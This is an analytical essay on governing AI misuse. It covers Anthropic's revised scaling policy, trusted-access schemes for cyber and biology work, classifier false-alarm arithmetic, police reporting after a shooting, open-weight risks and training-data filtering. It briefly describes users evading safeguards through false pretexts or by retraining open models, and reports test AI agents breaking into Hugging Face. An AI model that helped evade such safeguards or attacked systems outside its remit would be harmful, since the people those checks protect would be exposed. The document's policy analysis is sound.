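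Conformity also has drawbacks. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession as an objection to their argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The objection is also weaker for irreversible acts, such as releasing a model's weights.

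A vote among developers would leave out most of the people who thought frontier AI was too dangerous to build, because they didn't build it. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this problem in general terms, along with the related complaint that a vote among those who can act ignores the millions of people the act will affect.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons made with AI. The company pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Hegseth met Amodei the same day, but the Pentagon dispute was about contract terms rather than catastrophic risks.

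Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps both the argument and the admission.

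Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone. American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company. RAND describes a level of security that would stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and says it is "currently not possible".

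In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

The pledge had always been weaker than it looked. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor. The second widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably. Williams and Freund say that the company failed to correct that impression. But one commenter, in a discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible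 Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, doubted that Anthropic would really stop and wait for its safeguards to be good enough.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He credits the company for saying so openly instead of quietly breaking its word later. Williams and Freund also disliked the new version at first, then decided that honesty was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. But they still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a believable warning to the rest of the world, because it would have required a sacrifice. If Anthropic instead reports that the risk is too high but keeps selling, the warning will not have the same effect.

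Anthropic has kept its existing safeguards. It still promises to maintain its protections against people with basic training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It now also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and says it will try to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar. The main change is to future safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic would start with strict ones and relax them if competitors were lax, whereas now it starts with weaker ones and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

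The weakness in Anthropic's reasoning is that every developer can believe itself more responsible than whoever would overtake it. If they all act on that belief, none of them will ever pause. Conditional promises could help, because a developer that promises to act only if the others do gives up nothing when they refuse. Anthropic has made some promises of this kind, but they take effect only if it can be confident that other developers are doing the same, which requires somebody to check.

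The reasoning also fits some safeguards better than others. Security against the best state hackers is slow and expensive, so if only one company insisted on it, that company might well fall behind. But Anthropic's policy also classes controls that would stop even a chief executive from getting round a company's internal rules as recommendations for the whole industry, and it is hard to see why a company would need to wait for its rivals before restraining its own chief executive. Anthropic does plan to log all critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by insiders.

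Limits can still spread from one developer to others, at least when developers give up little by adopting them. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have done so. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. Williams and Freund worry that the retreat from the policy will spread in the same way, because companies that copied the first version can now cite the third as an excuse.

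### Who may set the limits

Even if a developer could enforce its limits, people disagree about whether it should be the one to set them. Those who want developers to refuse harmful uses argue that anyone who makes a tool shares responsibility for its foreseeable harm. Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023) borrows "moral outsourcing", the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury's term for blaming an algorithm for what its makers did. The article draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought ordinary people could do great evil by following instructions without question. It adds that the people who build AI mostly have good intentions.

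Its example is leaded petrol. Thomas Midgley, who invented it, knew that lead was poisonous because it had made him ill. There were less harmful ways to stop engines knocking, but nobody developed them until legislators changed the incentives.

A developer is still responsible for the misuse it assists if its defence is that a refused customer would go to a rival, though the rival does affect how much good a refusal does. A getaway driver is guilty even if the robbers had a second driver waiting. A better defence is that the developer couldn't foresee the misuse, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can't predict what each of them will do. But this defence weakens with every misuse report. After the case in Mali, no developer can claim to be surprised by a request for a program to search a whole country's phone records.

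Hegseth takes the opposing view, that an unelected supplier should not decide what the government may lawfully do. His argument rests on the authority of voters and courts, so it is strong where they can remove or restrain a leader and has almost no force in Iran, where the law may permit exactly what the police want. It is also weaker when an elected leader is trying to escape those checks. Somebody must then decide which governments still deserve deference, and a company that does so is making the kind of political judgement Hegseth objects to.

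Carnegie Council's article raises part of this worry, although it argues that developers should take more responsibility. It criticises Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, for saying that the industry should write its own rules because nobody in government could get them right. On this view, developers should help design safeguards but not choose which ones the public needs. A company can refuse to take part in a harm without claiming authority over other people, but when it is the only supplier, its refusal works as a veto.

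The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court but does not want privacy to depend on the company. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) argues that the government may not punish a company for declining to help with mass surveillance. EFF also objects that a few powerful people at the Pentagon and an AI company were deciding in private contract talks how much surveillance Americans must accept. It blames Congress for leaving people's privacy to "the whims of private companies" and calls for legislation.

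EFF also notes that Judge Lin did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers use its technology are protected speech. A future government might therefore find a lawful way to pressure a company over its limits, as long as the government wasn't retaliating for public criticism.

EFF's position deals with substitution better than the other two. If American law forbade an agency to buy location data on everyone, the ban would apply whether the agency used Claude, ChatGPT or its own model. Companies also wouldn't have to decide what a legitimate government may do. But a legislature has to pass the law and courts have to enforce it, so this approach offers the least protection to people whose ruler controls both.

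### Whether developers lack moral boundaries

Most large AI developers publish long lists of forbidden uses and close accounts that break the rules, so some critics are wrong to say that the industry has no moral boundaries. The criticism is closest to true when a developer releases a model's weights under a licence with no restrictions on use, as DeepSeek did with R1, although the developer may still impose limits on its own chatbot.

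Developers have different limits and can change them. Their rules agree most where they have the least to lose by refusing. This suggests that both conviction and potential losses shape the limits, but it doesn't prove that the convictions are insincere. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business to keep two of its limits, and in the same week it dropped a pledge that it thought competition had made unworkable.

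### What other sciences managed

Scientists have faced the same problem before. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a very powerful chain reaction. He decided to tell nobody, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others did the same. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues, which led to Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, but the work continued without him.

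Biologists did better at setting shared limits in the 1970s. They had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop such experiments until they had discussed the risks together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on conditions for resuming the work.

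The moratorium was easier than a pause in AI would be because it was short and had a clear end. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, hardly anyone was yet making money from it, and the researchers themselves would have been among the first to fall ill in an accident. The Asilomar conference was about accidents, and its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, so it offers little evidence of whether scientists could have agreed on what to refuse a government.

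Governments dealt with those weapons separately. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries to do the same, and in 1972 the Biological Weapons Convention banned developing or possessing such weapons. One country's restraint spread to others in this case, but the United States gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons and germs are unreliable on a battlefield.

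The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the treaty had no inspectors to investigate. Most countries have nevertheless kept to the ban, and no government today openly defends having such weapons, so a state that wants them must hide the work. Aum Shinrikyo was not bound by any treaty or restrained by shame, but its lack of skill held it back.

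Scientific journals have also agreed on limits without a law. After two studies that some thought might help people develop biological weapons, a group of journals began screening papers for information that was especially easy to misuse. Bostrom and colleagues think this may have helped, since an author turned down by one journal could not simply go to another in the group. Today an author could post the paper online instead.

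Many of the biologists at Asilomar also depended on grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which had an interest in safety. In 1976 it turned their agreement into detailed guidelines and made compliance a condition of its funding. AI developers have no common funder with such an interest. They get most of their money from investors and customers, who can move to a competitor. The Pentagon is one of the few customers important enough to impose conditions on several developers at once, and in 2026 it used that influence to demand fewer limits.

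## Controlling who may use hosted models

A developer has a good deal of control over its own hosted models, though it can't set limits for its rivals. Determined users have sometimes got past each kind of safeguard, so developers use several at once, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

### From sign-up to the police

When someone opens an account, the provider of a hosted model can check their email address, payment card and apparent location. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers also copy banks' "Know Your Customer" checks and compare users with lists of known scammers, potential terrorists and organisations under American trade restrictions. These checks miss first-time criminals who are not yet on a list, people who hide their location, and anyone with a stolen access key, whom the provider will take for the key's rightful owner.

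Anthropic now requires proof of identity for some Claude features. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, the user must present a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans, student cards or digital licences. These checks make it harder for one person to open several accounts under different names, but they don't show what that person plans to do.

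His request then reaches the model, which its developer has trained to refuse harmful work. The model can take account of everything in the conversation, so it will probably refuse if he mentions the ransom. But if he claims that the hospital hired him to test its defences, the model can't check with the hospital.

Separate filters check the request and the answer. Many are classifiers, small AI models trained to recognise one kind of content, and they can block an answer that the main model would otherwise give. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company built one. Its staff wrote rules about which biology questions to block, asked experts to comment, prepared training examples that followed the rules, and tested the result. As a safety margin, they designed the classifier to block some requests that are very probably harmless.

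At first that margin was very large. Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, launched with almost all biology requests blocked. A weaker model answered the blocked requests instead. In August Anthropic replaced the classifier, and in its own tests the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The announcement gives no figure for harmful requests that the new classifier misses, so readers cannot tell whether the change reduced safety.

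A classifier works from the text it is given, and each of a patient attacker's requests may look like ordinary programming. The provider can look for patterns over weeks of use, which is how Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian drone team. This requires records, and Anthropic keeps conversations with its Mythos models for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Its reviewers still can't see what the same attacker asked another company's model or did on their own computer.

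Banks and hospitals often don't want a supplier to store their data. For them, Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps conversations on storage the customer controls, where software checks them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the customer also does any human review by default. This should work well for a bank with one dishonest employee, but if the company itself is misusing the model, the reviewer may be the person who triggered the alert.

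Once the provider is convinced that a user is misusing its model, it can ban him, but he keeps whatever he has already obtained and may return under another name. The provider can also warn others. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. Another developer can then search its own records for him, and police can check whether he has a criminal record and can arrest him.

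### A million false alarms

Providers looking for attackers, like secret police looking for organisers, get mostly false alarms when the people they want are rare. Suppose a company has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are malicious, and its detector flags 99% of the malicious users and 0.1% of the rest. It would raise 990 true alarms and about a million false ones, so only about one in 1,000 flagged users would be malicious. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 21,000 people a full working day.

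A second check makes an alarm much more reliable if it is independent of the first. Before any check, the odds that a user is malicious are about 1 to 1,000,000. The detector is 990 times as likely to flag a malicious user (99%) as an innocent one (0.1%), so an alarm multiplies the odds by 990, to roughly 1 to 1,000. A second alarm from an equally accurate, independent check multiplies them by 990 again, to about 1 to 1.

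| | Malicious users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Chance that a flagged user is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent checks | 980 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Two checks that share some mistakes | 980 | 101,000 | 1% |

With two independent checks, about 40 people could review the remaining alarms in a day, at a cost of only ten missed offenders.

The last row shows what happens if 10% of the innocent users who set off the first check are certain to set off the second as well. This could easily happen, because two classifiers trained on similar examples may flag the same crime novelists, and a tired reviewer who trusts the software may accept its result. A useful second check draws on different information, such as the account's payment history or confirmation from the user's employer. Real classifiers also assess messages rather than people, so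 an innocent user who sends thousands of messages has thousands of chances to set one off.

The company needs more certainty before it takes more serious action. Sending a million innocent people's questions to a slightly weaker model would only annoy them, but the same evidence wouldn't justify closing their accounts, let alone reporting them to the police.

The company can also examine a smaller group in which malicious users are more common. If a million users ask about breaking into computers, and 500 of the malicious users are among them, the same detector produces 495 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so a third of the alarms are real. The company doesn't examine the other half of the malicious users, but they aren't asking for help with hacking.

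### Trusted access

Under trusted access, a provider gives sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. A member of a hospital's verified security team should be far less likely to be an attacker than a member of the general public, so the provider can relax its filters for the team and still be less likely to help an attacker.

OpenAI and Anthropic initially controlled access in different ways. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced automated identity checks for individuals who wanted fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. By April it planned to admit thousands of people and hundreds of security teams, and Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. Anthropic at first gave access by invitation only. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms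 had Mythos through Project Glasswing in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explained that access was limited because neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a wider release.

The two companies' schemes have since become similar. Anthropic now accepts individuals in its lowest tier, and OpenAI reserves the least restricted use of its newest models for organisations. The table shows the schemes in late 2026, as the companies describe them.

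| Scheme | Who can qualify | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, the planned work, account security | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also proof of professional testing work and background checks on staff | Authorised practice attacks and the tools for them |
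| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems, in a review with the US government | Practice attacks on systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity, intended use and risk | Fewer refusals on several models, but usually not on GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | The same factors, in a separate approval | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra, and some specialised cyber models |
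| OpenAI biology research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation and research purpose | Approved research with its general models |
| Anthropic life sciences | Life scientists, at first only in US organisations | Vetting developed with the US government | Mythos with looser limits on biology |

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone may use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in software, but requests to write a program that exploits a flaw go to a weaker model. Approved teams can use Mythos 5.1 to help write such programs.

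Access to GPT-6 Astra works similarly. Customers with Blue approval normally get the standard refusals unless their organisation also has Red approval. OpenAI removed that exception for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers must use Red approval to avoid those refusals. They need a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is unusually specific about the evidence it requires. A small firm that tests other companies' defences can qualify for Red Team Access with a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It takes the applicant's word for other things, including the background checks.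 OpenAI's criteria are vaguer. One is the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which makes a rejection hard to dispute.

Whatever a customer's tier of approval, Anthropic bans extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data, and keeps its biology filters on. Neither company lets approved customers pass their access on to others. An approved company needs separate permission from Anthropic to use Claude on its clients' systems.

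The biology schemes require more information about institutions. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, only organisations can apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI also asks the organisation to confirm that it has a way to report misconduct, has a named person who watches for threats from its own staff, and will tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse.

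The last conditions address a weakness of vetting. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He died before any trial, and a panel of the National Academies later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove his guilt. If the FBI was right, the sender would have passed any test of identity, qualifications and affiliation.

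Developers have good reasons to restrict access more tightly for biology than for software security. Volunteers working alone at home maintain software that large companies depend on, and they need to find its flaws before criminals do. Few people outside laboratories have a comparable reason to study dangerous viruses. Nobody can recall a virus once it has been released, whereas a programmer can repair a software flaw even after an attack.

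### Deciding what to restrict

Anderljung and Hazell also describe options other than restricting users. A developer can make a model worse at a harmful task, for example by removing material from its training data, as OpenAI did with violent and sexual images for its picture generator DALL-E 2. Nobody can then get the ability by lying about who they are, but legitimate users lose it too. A developer can also leave the ability in place and restrict what people do with it.

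Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes one way to restrict how customers use a model. Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own software for flaws and suggest repairs. This is what most of them need, and a product built for it is much less useful to an attacker than an open-ended conversation with the same model.

Anderljung and Hazell's conditions for restricting a capability (high potential harm, inadequate alternatives and a narrow way to intervene) support restricting some capabilities but not others. Help with dangerous viruses clearly meets the first condition, and it meets the second because DNA screening has too many gaps to be an adequate alternative. The original Fable 5 filter failed the third because it blocked school biology along with virology. The August version came closer to meeting that condition.

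Locating people from photographs is a harder case. The harm to a dissident can be grave, and once the police have his photograph, almost nothing else protects him. But journalists use the same ability to check war footage, and families use it to work out where old holiday pictures were taken. A ban would hurt all of them. A limit on processing thousands of strangers' photographs would affect fewer legitimate users and hinder a secret police force most.

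Some measures make misuse easier to investigate rather than preventing it. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that a provider could trace a text to the user who generated it if the police had a warrant. Anthropic puts an invisible statistical watermark in text from models released after 2 August 2026, but the watermark contains no information about the user. An investigator might learn from it that Claude had probably helped to write a threatening letter, but not who the user was.

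### What the restrictions cost

Controls on hosted models most obviously hinder legitimate researchers. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from researchers who learned that Fable 5 would send their questions to an older model, even though Anthropic was promoting Fable 5 for drug discovery. Anthropic admitted in August that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research. It also explained that a better filter would not fully solve the problem, giving the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed captopril from parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash, so a filter that blocked research on dangerous venoms would have blocked the drug too. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also acknowledges "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

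These controls also reduce users' privacy. Companies have to keep conversations to recognise suspicious patterns, and collect images of passports and faces to verify identities. Anthropic leaves the images with a contractor, Persona, and promises not to train its models on them or share them for marketing, but both companies must obey valid legal demands. An exile who criticises a powerful government may reasonably refuse to attach a passport to her questions, even though she is among the people whom safeguards should protect. Requiring identification only for the riskiest capabilities, such as writing attack software, limits this problem because few exiles need them.

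Vetting also favours organisations that already have certificates, lawyers and time. A hospital in a poor country may have one person with no formal security qualification looking after its computers. That person could apply for Anthropic's lowest tier as an individual, but would need a paid account and might not know the scheme exists.

Nationality has mattered even more. In June 2026, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Soon afterwards, American export controls made its successor model, Mythos 5, temporarily unavailable. When the government allowed Anthropic to restore it, only some American organisations got access. Mythos 5.1 was also available only to American organisations at first. Criminals can attack hospitals anywhere, so delaying foreign defenders by several months is a serious drawback of a rule meant to improve security.

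These schemes also give the companies a new kind of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depend on access to models. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI reserves similarly broad rights over its biology customers. Neither scheme offers an appeal outside the company. The American government also has influence, because it helps review applicants and can block a release. This is a mild version of the exclusive access that worries Forethought, because many competing organisations have the models. An independent appeals body would further limit the companies' power at little risk to security.

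### When to tell the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over messages about gun violence. Some employees had wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. It contacted the police only after the shooting.

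When the attack happened, neither Canada nor the United States had a general law requiring an AI company to report a user who might become violent. American law requires online providers to report sexual images of children that they discover. It allows but does not require them to give the authorities a user's messages without a warrant if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Canadian privacy law has a similar exception for emergencies. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten a person's life or safety, but it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

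People who want a stronger duty often compare chatbots to therapists. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask more questions at the next session, whereas an AI company has only text from a stranger, which may be fiction.

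Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives after the *Journal*'s report. The company told them that it had relaxed its criteria and could now report a user who had not revealed a target, a method and a date. It said that it would have reported the attacker under the new rules. It had also discovered that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

The decision in June 2025 looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked then. To judge it fairly, outsiders would need to know how many other accounts OpenAI closed for similar messages, and how many of those users later hurt anyone. Suppose a company closes 10,000 accounts a year for violent messages, and ten of the users will later attack someone. If it reports all 10,000 users, the police receive 1,000 names for each attacker. If it reports only the 500 who mention a particular victim or a weapon they own, and six of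 the attackers are among them, the police receive about 83 names for each attacker, but the company leaves the other four unreported.

Unnecessary reports to the police can do harm. Armed officers at the door of someone who is mentally ill can make a crisis worse, and people who expect their confessions to reach the police may stop confiding in anyone. But the police can often add the independent check that the company lacks. In Tumbler Ridge, officers had visited the attacker's home over concerns about mental health and had once removed guns, which they later returned. OpenAI did not know this, and the police did not know about the messages. Each was weak evidence alone, but together they would have justified a much closer look.

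This is a strong argument for reporting some users before the company is sure, provided a person has reviewed the messages and the police receive only what they need to assess the threat. The law could reasonably require such reports when the messages suggest a serious danger to someone's life. Companies should also publish how many reports they make and how many prove useful, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the threshold for reporting is too low.

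A broad duty to report lawbreakers, like the one in China's rules on generative AI, is dangerous wherever criticising the ruler is a crime. Even a duty limited to violence depends on honest police, so a company that reports threats to police in Canada may have to refuse the same help to police in Iran.

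## Open weights, theft, copying and chip exports

Identity checks, filters and account bans stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. The filters are separate programs, so someone who runs their own copy of the model can leave them out. The model's tendency to refuse is part of its weights, but a user can change those with further training. The developer also has no account to close and no record of the user's requests.

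AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the loss is also permanent. When Anthropic's first biology filter for Fable 5 blocked far too much, the company replaced it for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

### How far open models lag

A developer that keeps its weights private can control a new ability only until open-weight models have it too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. It would be six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than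 the model it was catching up with.

The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and that companies don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

In AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models of February. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model from November 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release but was still well behind the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor,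 GLM-5.3.

| Who measured it | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter method |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is closing. Closed models also improve in jumps. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match them.

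Restricting access to a new model therefore seems to give defenders months rather than years. Suppose the model can find serious flaws in software that 1,000 hospitals use, and each month a fifth of the hospitals still exposed make the repairs. If attackers got a similar model after four months, about 410 hospitals would still be exposed, and after seven months, about 210. If export rules or slow vetting kept the hospitals from using the model for the first three months, 800 would still be exposed after four. How quickly defenders get access can matter as much as how long attackers are delayed.

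Attacks with open models can also be cheap. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. In AISI's tests, one simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

### The case for open release

Outsiders can examine open weights without the developer's permission. AISI says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires this. Access to the weights could help auditors find secret loyalties, which they have had trouble finding by questioning a model. But methods for reading a model's weights are still immature, and the weights don't come with the training data, in which Lamerton and Roger found the clearest signs of tampering.

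Users of open models are also less dependent on a few companies and governments. In 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and American export controls cut foreign organisations off from Mythos 5. Nobody could have withdrawn a model that those organisations ran themselves. But in practice, independence from American companies often means relying on Chinese ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese developers the global default for open-weight AI and warns that they are subject to Beijing's content rules. It proposes giving American developers the exemption from competition law that they want in order to cooperate against theft and copying. In return, they would publish capable models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

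Open models can help defenders too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the French non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. The incident supports Delangue's claim for companies with skilled engineers, but it is weak evidence about hospitals, because Hugging Face is one of the world's best-equipped AI companies.

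The argument for open weights most relevant to tyranny is that they help people whom an authoritarian state would cut off. OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve customers in China, and Chinese providers must report users who break the law. A dissident who runs an open model on her own computer leaves no record of her conversations on anyone else's. It also helps her that open models are easy to retrain. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors forbid. But terrorists can also retrain open models to remove the safeguards.

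Dissidents and the secret police can both download an open-weights model, but the police can afford many more computers to run it on. A dissident may use it to translate a few documents, while the police use it to read everyone's messages.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that critics of open release should measure its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause by other means. To do this, an analyst would name a specific threat, establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, look for evidence that the release makes it worse, and assess how easily society could adapt. Most of the studies the paper reviews left out some of these steps.

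A secret police force would gain almost nothing if another developer published a model that was only as good as Kimi K3 at working out where photographs were taken. A model that matched Mythos Preview would have a much higher marginal risk, because no open model offers that ability today.

OpenAI tried to measure this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That version still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and only slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk. OpenAI was not an impartial judge, because it wanted to release the model, but this was a better test than counting how often the unaltered model refused.

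Judging each release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of models already available, can miss risk that builds up over many releases. Every developer can use its competitor's latest model as the baseline. If each of ten releases adds only 5% to the risk left by the one before, the total rises by 63%. An evaluator could detect this increase by also comparing each new model with those available on a fixed date, such as two years earlier.

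Supporters of open release should have to meet the same test, by showing what the newest model adds to older ones. It may add little for a researcher studying how models work, who can often use last year's open model, or for a dissident who needs a translation. It adds more for a company defending itself against attackers who have the latest tools. This favours publishing most models some time after they cease to be the best, and delaying longer those whose added abilities would mainly help attackers. The case for delay is strongest in biology, because a software update cannot protect people from a biological attack.

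A check before release matters more for an open model than for a hosted one, yet the American government's plan for voluntary vetting would exempt open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Some developers act without being told to. For example, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights to complete safety work, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi).

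### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can try to make an open model that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered a model's training data to remove documents that could help with biological threats. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, then a classifier to select which of those to remove. They compared models they had trained on the filtered and unfiltered data, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

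The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions related to biological weapons, and about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with earlier kinds of protection. An attacker would also have to collect the text, which is difficult for the novices the safeguard is mainly meant to stop.

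The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the request, so a model connected to a search engine might find and use what its developer had removed. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, and tests on small models can't rule this out.

Filtering also depends on sorting millions of documents correctly. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect of mistakes. During training, they steered dangerous knowledge into one part of the model, then deleted that part. Dangerous material that nobody had labelled tended to end up there too. Recovering the deleted knowledge took seven times as much retraining as recovering knowledge that an older method had removed from a finished model. Their largest model had only 254 million parameters, and they used general biology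 as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so it is unclear how well this would work on a frontier model.

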